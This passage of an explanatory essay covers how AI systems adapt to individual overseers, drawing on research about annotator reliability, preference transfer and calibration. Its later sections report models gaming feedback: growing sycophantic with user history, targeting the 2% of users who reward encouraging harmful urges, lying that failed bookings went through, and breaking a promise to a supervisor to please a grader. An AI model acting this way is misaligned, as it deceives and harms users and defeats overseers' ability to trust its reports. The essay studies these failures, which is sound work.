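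Monitoring becomes harder when pay depends on it, because annotators adjust their effort to the test. If their effort were fixed, the chance of a wrong verdict would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the rate slows to 1/√(n log n) when annotators respond to the incentive, so going from 10 questions to 100 helps by a factor of only about 4.5.

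Checks take time and reduce the amount of usable data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete answer pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. In a law firm, a planted error could reach a client. A known answer also exists only where people agree on the standard, so there is none for how long this supervisor's reports should be.

### Repeated items and the option to abstain

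Asking people the same question more than once helps to tell lasting disagreement from noise. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) consider a group that splits evenly between two answers. Everyone may be choosing more or less at random, half the group may firmly prefer each answer, or nobody may have a preference. If each person answers only once, anonymously, and must choose, the data look the same in all three cases.

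Asking the same people again separates the first two. The measure of lasting disagreement, τ, is given by

τ = 2 × (disagreement between different people − disagreement between one person's two answers)

If people are split into firm opposing camps, two chosen at random disagree half the time but nobody contradicts herself, so τ is 1. If everyone chooses at random, people disagree with each other half the time and contradict themselves just as often, so τ is 0. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues' rule is to ask further questions if many people abstain, personalise if lasting disagreement is high, and otherwise average out the noise.

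This method needs a lot of data. In one simulated setting, the formal guarantee of classifying a single question correctly with 95% probability requires about 36,000 ordinary choices, 9,100 repeated pairs and 570 choices with an option to abstain. The simulations, which had no human participants, used 512 ordinary choices and at most 64 of each other kind, and only the combination of all three reliably led to the right action. A few repeated items can at best give a rough idea of how noisy a single new overseer is.

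Having the supervisor score the same report twice also can't expose a mistake she makes every time. If she always skims long reports, she will give the report a 50 again next month, and her error will look like a stable preference. The second reading has to differ from the first, for example by starting with a list of the main findings, but asking for that suggests that the assistant expected a higher score.

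### Asking her, or asking someone else

Asking "Were these reports too long, or did they leave something out?" can separate all three readings of the low scores at once. The question is more useful when the assistant is less sure. Suppose a report of the wrong length wastes ten minutes of the supervisor's time and a question takes her one minute to answer. If the assistant's best guess has a 50% chance of being wrong, asking saves her four minutes on average on the next report alone. If the chance is 5%, guessing wastes only half a minute on average, so the question isn't worth asking unless the answer will also help with many later reports.

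These calculations assume that she answers accurately. Saravanan and colleagues' rule covers when to ask but not how well people answer. Huang and colleagues found that people can be poor judges of their own strictness, so a question about particular reports is probably safer than "Are you a strict marker?" She may also give a polite answer rather than an accurate one.

The table left out the possibility that the reports were bad, which a second overseer can test. If a colleague gives the same five reports about 70, the low scores probably come from the supervisor's preferences, habits or mistakes. The colleague's scores don't show which, and he has his own scoring convention. This test doubles the reading time, so it makes most sense when the assistant is about to change how it works for everyone.

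When several people are available, a system can also choose whom to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most accurate teacher is not always the most informative. They give each teacher a consistency multiplier, β, in the Bradley-Terry formula:

| Reward difference between A and B | Careful teacher (β = 10) picks A | Less careful teacher (β = 1) picks A |
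|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 62% |
| 2 | Almost 100% | 88% |

A careful teacher quickly shows that option A is better than option B but rarely reveals by how much. How often a less careful teacher mistakenly chooses B reveals the size of the difference, because people make more mistakes when two options are close.

Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations with 21 teachers and found that choosing the most informative teacher for each question worked better than always asking the most accurate one or choosing at random. Their method started with accurate teachers, to learn which features were good or bad, and moved to less accurate ones to learn how much each feature mattered. But it assumes that the system knows every teacher's β and that all the teachers want the same thing. Neither assumption holds for a new overseer. If teachers had opposite tastes in length, their preferences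 would cancel out, as they do in a pooled reward model.

### When a departure from the average is an error

These tests can show that the supervisor really does prefer short reports, but not whether the assistant should act on that preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. On the extension model, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. On the evidence model, they provide independent evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. On the authority model, they have some right to decide how the system behaves.

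Suppose nine of the firm's supervisors are happy with long reports and the new one is not. What the assistant should do with her low scores depends on her role:

| Model | Status of her low scores | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | An error, if the designers approve of long reports | Overrule her |
| Evidence about a fact | One piece of evidence against nine | Go with the majority, unless she knows more |
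| Evidence about preferences | An accurate report of one person's view | Record that a tenth of supervisors want short reports |
| Authority | A decision | Write shorter reports |

On the extension model, her scores are wrong even if they express her wishes perfectly, because her wishes are not the target. On a factual question, a majority can provide overwhelming evidence. If ten supervisors check whether a date is correct, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, a nine-to-one split favours the majority by about 65,000 to 1. The same split on how long a report should be is no evidence that the supervisor who disagrees is mistaken about what she wants.

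Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority just by being an annotator. A group of annotators can acquire authority if it represents the population and the designers agree to be bound by its judgments. Coyne also notes that organisations can delegate authority to a role, so the supervisor can have it even though she represents nobody. If the firm has put her in charge of these reports, her instruction binds the assistant because of her position, even if all her colleagues disagree.

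Which practical tests make sense also depends on the model. Golden questions written by the designers fit the extension model, and Coyne cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which favoured annotators who agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time. High agreement between annotators is a reasonable goal for extension and for factual evidence. Both checks are unsuitable when annotators are meant to represent different preferences or exercise authority, because the checks remove the people whose dissent is supposed to count.

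Annotators may also interpret vague instructions differently. An annotator told only to judge whether answers are "helpful" may report her own taste, guess at company policy, or estimate what most people would say. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little. Two overseers with the same taste could score differently because they are answering different questions, and a system learning their conventions might mistake this for a difference in severity or preference and correct for the wrong thing.

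Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a model for each. The paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't test whether this improves a trained system, and combining the separate judgements still means deciding how to weight them. But the idea suits the law firm well. Whether a date is correct is a question of evidence, so accepting the supervisor's word against the contract would be sycophancy. House style is a matter of extension, and the length of reports that only she reads is hers to decide. A single score of 50 mixes all three. If she scored accuracy, style and length separately, and only length was low, the assistant could shorten her reports and leave everyone else's unchanged.

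## When experience with earlier overseers misleads

Experience with earlier overseers helps a system work with similar people but can hinder it with others. Suppose 95 of the 100 supervisors an assistant has worked for wanted detailed reports, and people pick the version they prefer in 80% of comparisons. A new supervisor wants short reports. Each time she picks a short version, the odds that she prefers short reports quadruple. An assistant that started from even odds would favour short reports after one such choice. An assistant that started from odds of 19 to 1 in favour of detail, based on its earlier supervisors, would need three. Until then it serves her worse than an assistant with no experience would, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

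For most overseers the same prior helps, because it keeps the assistant from overreacting to one stray choice. The dispute is about whether the assistant can notice in time that an overseer is unusual.

### A test with 350 students

Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a test of this and an algorithm for it, CODuel (short for "collaborative dueling"). In the test, a chatbot can teach in six styles, such as rigorous proofs, worked examples or guiding questions. Students arrive one at a time, ask 24 questions each and never return. For every question, the system chooses two styles, shows the student an answer in each and records which one they prefer. It starts with no data, so it must learn about the population from its own sessions.

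A language model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the students from short written descriptions. Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons, and the model's judgments matched theirs about as often (74% and 73%) as the two agreed with each other (70%). The model therefore seems to read the descriptions much as a person would, but no real students took part.

The test counts how far both answers fall short of the best one available:

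regret = 2 × value of the best answer − value of the first answer shown − value of the second

Suppose the three best answers to a question are worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 to a student. Showing the first and third gives a regret of 0.4. A system with perfect knowledge would still have a regret of 0.1, because it has to show two different answers. The excess regret is the remaining 0.3, which better knowledge could have avoided. Each method's score is the percentage of excess regret it removes compared with choosing styles at random, so random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 100.

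### How CODuel limits its trust in the population

CODuel describes earlier students with a mixture of patterns, each with typical tastes and a spread around them. The mixture also includes a very broad component that isn't tied to any particular taste, which leaves room for students unlike any seen so far. After n students, this component gets at least 20/(20 + n) of the starting probability, which is 50% after 20 students, 17% after 100 and 5% after 350.

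Each choice then shifts probability towards the component that predicted it best. Suppose the broad component starts with 10% of the total probability and gives each of a new student's choices a probability of 50%, while the learned patterns give them 30%. After five choices, the broad component has 59% of the total. PLASTIC's library of types has no such component.

An evidence gate adds a second safeguard by checking whether the population is worth using at all:

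1. Run two learners side by side, one that starts from the population mixture and one that learns only from the current student.
2. Have both predict each choice before the student makes it.
3. After each session, record how much better the population learner predicted that student's choices, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities.
4. Let the population learner choose the styles for the next student only if at least eight students have finished and its average advantage exceeds half a standard error. Otherwise, let the other learner choose.

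Half a standard error is a lenient threshold, because a population learner that was really no better or worse would exceed it about 31% of the time by chance.

### What happened with new students

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of 350 students, none of whom they had used in designing it. In the first group, each student followed one of eight new descriptions, such as an engineer with a deadline. In the second, every student had a different combination of seven traits, and the third added personal quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. The scores were:

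| Method | Eight new descriptions | Mixed traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer (learns each student alone) | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Pooled model | 17 | 31 | 33 |
| Meta-TS (learns a population mean) | 23 | 34 | 35 |
| HierTS (learns a population mean) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best weights for each student, chosen in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

CODuel's advantage over no transfer grew with experience. Its excess regret was 14 to 16% lower for the first quarter of the students and 27 to 31% lower for the last quarter.

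Meta-TS and HierTS treat each student as a variation on a population mean. They did better than learning without transfer in the second and third groups but worse in the first, probably because the mean was a poor guide there. In the first group, shared tastes explained only 7% of the variation in how highly students valued the styles, compared with 13% in the other groups. Lasting differences between students explained 50%, compared with 30 to 35% in the other groups. This corresponds to a larger τ² in the shrinkage formula, so a system should have moved further from the mean.

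The settings made this worse. The researchers had tuned both methods on earlier students, who were more alike, and the best settings allowed people only a thousandth as much variance around the mean as the no-transfer learner did. But retuning on the new students raised the scores to 24 at most. The prior may not be the only cause, because both methods choose styles by sampling at random from the plausible ones, which hurts performance when the range is wide.

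When a second model judged the answers, CODuel again came first in all three groups, while HierTS scored below no transfer in two of them (20 versus 42, and 29 versus 40).

Detailed knowledge of earlier people can also mislead. The researchers gave one system the exact preferences of the eight kinds of student they had used during development. It scored 54 when those students asked about new topics, but only 23 with the eight new kinds of student, again below the 30 scored without transfer.

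CODuel benefited most from knowing how people differ. Replacing its mixture with one narrow pattern raised excess regret by 9 to 30%. Replacing it with a single bell curve whose spread the system had learned made results 7% worse in the first group and about 2% better in the other two. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) provides similar evidence from a method that uses a language model's estimates as the starting point for a new person. The method learned from people's choices more slowly than hierarchical models did, mainly because it assumed the same spread in every direction. Giving it a hierarchical model's spread made it learn faster on all but one dataset.

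### When there is nothing to transfer

Puech and colleagues ran a negative control, a test in which a method should have no effect. They simulated users whose tastes had no common structure, so earlier users revealed nothing about later ones. Without its gate, CODuel's excess regret was 13% higher than with no transfer. With the gate, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Other methods that share information between users did 48 to 207% worse than no transfer.

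In a second control, they shuffled the names of the six styles separately for each simulated student. CODuel performed within about 1% of no transfer, with or without its gate. Removing the gate made no clear difference in two of the three main groups and improved results by 1.5% in the third, which had mixed traits. The gate is therefore a safeguard that does little harm and helps only if the population turns out to be useless.

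### Losses that an average can hide

CODuel helped some kinds of student more than others. Among the eight new kinds, its score ranged from 29 for someone retaking a course to 61 for a humanities graduate. It beat CoLSTIM, which learns each student separately, by 4 to 23 points on all eight. These figures are averages over 43 or 44 students of each kind, so they can't show whether using the population lowered the score for particular students.

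The gate also tests only an average. Suppose that after ten students, the population learner has predicted nine students' choices better than the other learner, with an advantage of 1 for each on the logarithmic scale. For the tenth student, it gave the actual choices a probability 55 times lower than the other learner did, a disadvantage of 4. The average advantage and its standard error are both 0.5, so the gate opens. If the eleventh student resembles the tenth, the system will start with the wrong expectations.

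Past success doesn't guarantee that the population learner will help the next student. Even if it had helped all 100 earlier students, it could still harm up to 3% of the population, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit also assumes that the next student comes from the same population, which may not be true in a new office or after the work changes. The gate stays open or closed for a whole session, so only the mixture can respond while the student is still there. Puech and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee against harmful transfer.

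All these results concern what people want. A wrong prior about a feedback convention could be harder to correct, because silence can seem to confirm it, as it did for SABL. When a student keeps choosing the short answer, those choices are clear evidence against a wrong prior about what the student wants.

### Borrowing only from similar people

A narrower prior may be safer. *P-GenRM* groups users around 50 prototypes, which represent common patterns of preference. A language model infers a new user's criteria from past choices, and the system finds the nearest prototype and the most similar users in that group. It then scores answers by the new user's criteria and by those of the similar users, and adds the two averages. The table shows how often this predicted real people's choices:

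| Criteria used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own, inferred once | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| The user's own, inferred 16 times | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The user's own, inferred 16 times, and 8 similar users' | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| The user's own, inferred 16 times, and 16 similar users' | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 similar users' only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Similar users' criteria helped when added to the person's own but were a poor substitute for them. Doubling the number of similar users removed the benefit, perhaps because the added users resembled the person less. On Chatbot Arena, the gains are small compared with the uncertainty, but the loss from relying on similar users alone is clear on both datasets.

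On PRISM, accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across prototypes. Weighting every prototype equally gave almost the same average as weighting every judgement equally (65.2% and 65.3%), so the method wasn't noticeably less accurate for the small groups as a whole. But a new user's few choices may still lead it to the wrong prototype, and it will then borrow from users who aren't similar to the new user.

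### Reporting uncertainty about a new person

A system could limit the damage if it measured its uncertainty about each new user. Lee and colleagues' variational reward factorization turns each of a new user's comparisons into a position in a shared space of preferences, with an uncertainty. It then combines these positions, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. For example, positions of 0 and 3 with uncertainties of 1 and 2 combine to a position of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.89. Finally, the method describes the user as a blend of shared patterns, according to how near each pattern is to the user.

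If the patterns in the blend disagree about two answers, the method becomes less confident. With μ as the average reward difference they predict and σ² as the variance of their predictions, the probability that the user picks the first answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)))

Suppose two patterns fit the supervisor equally well, and one predicts a reward difference of 4 and the other predicts 0. The average is 2, for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance that she picks the first answer. The formula that accounts for the variance, which is 4 here, gives 78%.

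Lee and colleagues compared the method with others on people outside the training set. With simulated users of very diverse tastes, it predicted 95.1% of new users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a pooled model. The method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* had beaten a pooled model in that paper's tests, but here it did worse than the pooled model on new users, predicting only 81.1% of their choices, compared with 94.4% for users it had trained on.

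Variational reward factorization also gave better-calibrated probabilities in three of four settings. Among the real people in PRISM, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the pooled model. These figures combine new users with those in the training data. The method has no equivalent of CODuel's broad component. Its weights on the shared patterns always add up to 1, so it still represents someone unlike any of them as a blend of them, possibly with high confidence.

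*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Bayesian Pairwise Merging, which uses no data from other users. Developers train one version of a language model for each quality they can score, such as coherence or imagery in a story. The method then uses a new user's comparisons to infer a range of plausible weights for each quality, and blends the versions according to the average weights. If the user has given no feedback, the method blends the versions evenly.

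In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its nominal 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. These intervals were well calibrated but hardly informative, since intervals based on the prior alone, which ignored the comparisons, did equally well and were slightly narrower. When the researchers set the prior as if people's weights were more equal than they were, coverage fell to between 71% and 77%. Well-calibrated intervals for a new overseer therefore depend on a good estimate of how much people differ.

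Here too, an average can hide failures, as Shen and colleagues warn about their own coverage results. Some simulated users cared mainly about three of the 16 qualities of a story, and average coverage for them was about 81%. Intervals that covered all 13 small weights and missed all three large ones would give the same figure, so a system could report good coverage while being wrong about everything a person cares about most.

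Caution also had a drawback. After 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the method's blend to an even one in 64 to 92% of the cases where they had a preference. But in 55 to 72% of cases, they liked the method's blend less than one fitted to their choices without any prior, even though the weights behind blends fitted this way varied more from one sample of choices to another.

### Acting while uncertain

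When several accounts of an overseer are still plausible, a system usually does better by hedging between them, as in the coach and proofreader example, than by acting as if one were true. When CODuel picked an account at random according to its probability and showed the styles preferred under that account, excess regret rose by 22% among the students used in development. Favouring the most optimistic plausible account raised it by 13%.

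A system can also accept a slightly worse result now to learn. CODuel estimates each pair's regret on the current question, adds the regret it expects on the remaining questions after seeing the student's choice, and shows the pair with the lowest total. Suppose a safe but uninformative pair has a regret of 0.3, while an informative pair has a regret of 0.5 but would cut later regret from 0.3 to 0.1 per question. With ten questions left after this one, the totals are 3.3 for the safe pair and 1.5 for the informative one, so CODuel shows the informative pair. On the last question it shows the safe pair, because there is no later regret to reduce.

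This foresight made little difference in practice, apparently because ordinary choices between good answers revealed enough without it. Removing it raised excess regret by 3.9% for the eight new kinds of student, lowered it by 1.4% for those with mixed traits, and left it about the same for those with quirks.

Asking the new user directly can help more. Bose and colleagues use earlier users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together, such as liking detailed explanations and worked examples. Their system, CAPE, then asks a new user the most informative questions and predicts the remaining preferences. Its results matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, and it needed at least 2.5 times fewer interactions. But CAPE still bases its predictions on patterns among earlier users, so it predicts the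 usual combination of preferences even for someone whose combination is unusual. The law firm's assistant should therefore ask directly about anything where a wrong guess would be serious, even if experience with earlier supervisors makes the answer look obvious.

The prior also helps most at the very beginning. In *Agentic-Priors*, a single choice by the new person erased the prior's accuracy advantage on three of seven datasets, although an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points lasted on three others. So an assistant can begin with the detailed reports that most supervisors wanted and attach a one-page version to the first few. If the new supervisor keeps choosing the one-page version, her choices should soon outweigh the habits of the other hundred supervisors.

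## Whether close adaptation reinforces an overseer's mistakes

An assistant that follows its supervisor's choices closely will also follow them where they are wrong. Suppose the law firm's supervisor wants accuracy above all, but a confident summary tends to please her more than a cautious one that flags doubtful clauses. Her feedback can then mislead the assistant in three ways:

- Fitting noise: her first few high scores happen to fall on summaries with short titles, so the assistant shortens its titles. More scores will correct this.
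- Learning a systematic mistake: the assistant correctly predicts that she will score confident summaries higher, and writes more of them. More scores will confirm the prediction.
- Learning to win approval: the assistant tries whatever raises her scores, and they rise when it leaves out a clause that would have worried her. She never preferred this, because she doesn't know the clause exists.

Suppose the assistant compares her average scores for the two kinds of summary and adopts the kind that is ahead. As in the earlier examples, a single score typically lands 20 points from her average for that kind of work. The table shows how often the assistant would wrongly adopt the confident kind:

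| Scores for each kind | If she scores cautious summaries 10 points higher | If she scores them 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 64% |
| 16 | 8% | 92% |
| 100 | Almost never | Almost always |

In the right-hand column, only the noise ever kept the assistant from making the wrong choice. Staying close to the average overseer would help if only this overseer made the mistake, because her colleagues' scores would offset it. It wouldn't help if most people made the same mistake. The assistant also can't easily recognise a consistent mistake, because it looks just like a preference.

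### Agreeing more with a familiar user

A model that knows more about a user often becomes more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 US college students, who sent 90 queries each on average. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's chat history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

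Some answers drew on the student's full conversations and others on a memory profile, a description of the student that a language model had extracted from them:

| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
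| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions matter more than the history. Part of the effect did not depend on the student, since unrelated conversations generated by ChatGPT raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The researchers also measured how well two models understood a student's personality, and found that it made no significant difference. The models seem to have become more agreeable in general rather than learning one person's mistakes.

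Explanations of political topics did depend on the person. The students rated how closely each explanation matched their views, from 1 to 4, and how accurately the model had guessed their politics, on a five-point scale. Each extra point of accuracy went with a match that was 0.20 points closer for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 points closer for GPT 4.1 Mini. History alone made no significant difference. Adapting to an individual in this way isn't always a mistake, since a model can explain a tax policy in terms a conservative would use without saying anything false.

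A model can also shift towards a user's view during a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's stated position moved towards theirs. Both shifts were larger when the chatbot had personal information about the person.

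Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have challenged. They put 3,298 such test messages to 14 models, each written for an invented user, and varied what the model read beforehand. The long conversations ran to 32,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words:

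| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| Profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 points |
| Profile, then a long conversation about maths, science and coding | +2.42 points |
| Personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Profile of someone else | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |

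The user's own profile raised the rate in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile had little effect, so simply adding a description of a person doesn't explain the increase. But personal conversations raised the rate even when they came from a different user, which again suggests that a friendly history can make a model more agreeable to anyone. These figures measure how sensitive models are to invented profiles, not how often real users receive such answers.

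### Approval from everyone at once

A model can become sycophantic without adapting to any particular person. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

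Giving user ratings more weight can make a system favor flattery over honesty, even if users' reactions stay the same and the system learns nothing about any individual. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 6 and a flattering one 4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them 5 and 8. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 5.9 to 4.4. At 40% the two are level, and at 50% the flattering answer leads by 6 to 5.5.

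OpenAI's tests before the launch looked good, but one of them, a trial with a small number of users, measured the same kind of approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

The case isn't a clean experiment, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of users. OpenAI says memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. Still, the new reward drew on the reactions of ChatGPT's users as a whole, which counts against treating the average overseer as a safe default. If every other overseer adds 10 points for flattery, shrinkage will pull the estimate of a new overseer's bonus towards 10, even if she dislikes flattery.

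The amount of this bias in human feedback depends on the source of the feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers in three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, where paid workers judged helpfulness, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values.

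Much of this preference was reasonable, because the gaps were often largest when the user was right. The collections differed most on claims that were wrong. When a user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. Whether more feedback would entrench sycophancy depends partly on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

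Further training can enlarge a small bias. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small language model with an AI judge instead of human overseers. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they trained one copy of the model with a scoring guide that emphasised it and another with a guide that emphasised its opposite. The first group's rate of inappropriate agreement was higher than the second's by 0.34 points after 10 training steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the problem lies in how particular guides define a value. For example, the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

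### Users who are easy to please

Training a model on user approval becomes more dangerous when the model can tell its users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use or theft. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but 2% gave one when the chatbot encouraged the urge. The model learned to encourage those 2% while still giving sound advice to the others.

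The majority's feedback protects susceptible users only while the model has to treat everyone the same way. Suppose the 2% of users who are susceptible approve only of encouragement, the other 98% approve only of sound advice, and approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1. A model that treats everyone alike scores 0.96 on average by giving sound advice and −0.96 by giving encouragement, so the feedback favours sound advice. A model that recognises the 2% can score 1 by encouraging them and giving everyone else sound advice.

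Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original model. These benchmarks mostly test behavior with ordinary users, and the model still behaved well with them.

Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotators who judge it, so it can't exploit their individual weaknesses. Learning a new overseer's habits removes some of that protection. They also expect this kind of exploitation to get worse if developers train a separate model for each user.

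The experiment used small models that are now old, and no real users. Later studies have tested stronger models and found related behaviour without training them on susceptible users. Jain and colleagues found that models were more sycophantic when given real people's histories. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without giving them any user profile. The models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the user's message signalled little openness to disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when it signalled a lot. People who resist correction seem to receive less of it, though neither study shows deliberate targeting.

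### Siding with the grader

A model trained for high scores may learn to pursue the scores themselves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model guides its behaviour by its idea of what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that aims to do the job well.

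To tell the two apart, the researchers made the grader's wishes conflict with someone else's:

1. Write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants double ones.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of a model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

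If the first copy uses them more often, the model is following the grader's preference. If the documents described only that preference, a change of style would be weak evidence of this, because the model might have inferred that its users shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. They put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. On average across 14 coding tests, the model favored the grader more strongly as training went on, while its choices between the other three changed little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a clear increase on two of the four main tests and mixed results on the other two.

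A further test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
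| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the earlier one when the documents described an honest grader, but much less honest when they didn't. A developer who tested it only under the first condition would have concluded that training had improved it.

The researchers checked the method on models that they had trained to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They also checked it on models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average pull towards the grader from 33 to 86 points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another.

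This grader is a program, and the model learned about it from thousands of documents, so the study gives no evidence that a model will pick up one person's habits from a few signals. It is relevant to what a model might do with those habits once it knew them. If the supervisor's scores were the reward, a reward-seeking assistant would have an incentive to learn her conventions quickly and accurately, so fast adaptation would not be evidence that it was pursuing her target.

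The label-reversal test couldn't settle the question, because an assistant that optimised only for approval would also change its behaviour when the overseer's choices were reversed. A contrastive test might settle it by training two copies of the assistant to expect opposite scoring habits from her. She would want the opposite of what she scores highly, and the test would check whether each copy follows what she wants or what she scores highly.

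### Keeping facts and rules fixed

Designers could avoid many of these problems if they could limit what the assistant adapts to each supervisor. It might learn that a 60 from this supervisor means "fine" and that she wants one page, while dates, legal rules and safety limits stay the same for everyone. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI similarly said that users should be able to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour where this is "safe and feasible".

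Correcting for how an overseer uses a rating scale is the safest kind of adaptation. Like Raj's correction, it normally keeps the summaries in the same order, so a wrong one won't move above a right one. Learning what the overseer's silence means is riskier because it determines which summaries the assistant treats as successes, and learning which summaries she prefers is riskier still.

How the fixed and adapted parts combine also matters. Suppose the supervisor's personal reward is 9 for a summary with a wrong date and 7 for an accurate one. If accuracy earns 1 extra point, the wrong summary still wins by 9 to 8. If the system first rejects every summary with a wrong date, good style can't make up for the error.

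But a filter protects only against errors it can detect. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In one task, a chatbot had learned to tell users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. The filter stopped the lie, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second model had more trouble recognising as harmful. Mixing in safety training data didn't help much either, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

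Style and substance are also hard to separate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher showing that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Most people would consider warmth harmless to adapt. Before the GPT-4o launch, some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about the model's change of tone than about sycophancy.

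Current systems don't reliably keep facts fixed when they remember a user. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, built a benchmark of 1,700 questions about 20 users to measure over-personalisation, which includes dragging in irrelevant personal details, repeating them, and sycophancy. They tested six models with four kinds of memory. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower than without memory. About half of the questions concern repetition, so the results on false factual claims are more relevant here. A score of 100 means that the model resisted every such claim:

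| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 37.8 to 44.4 |
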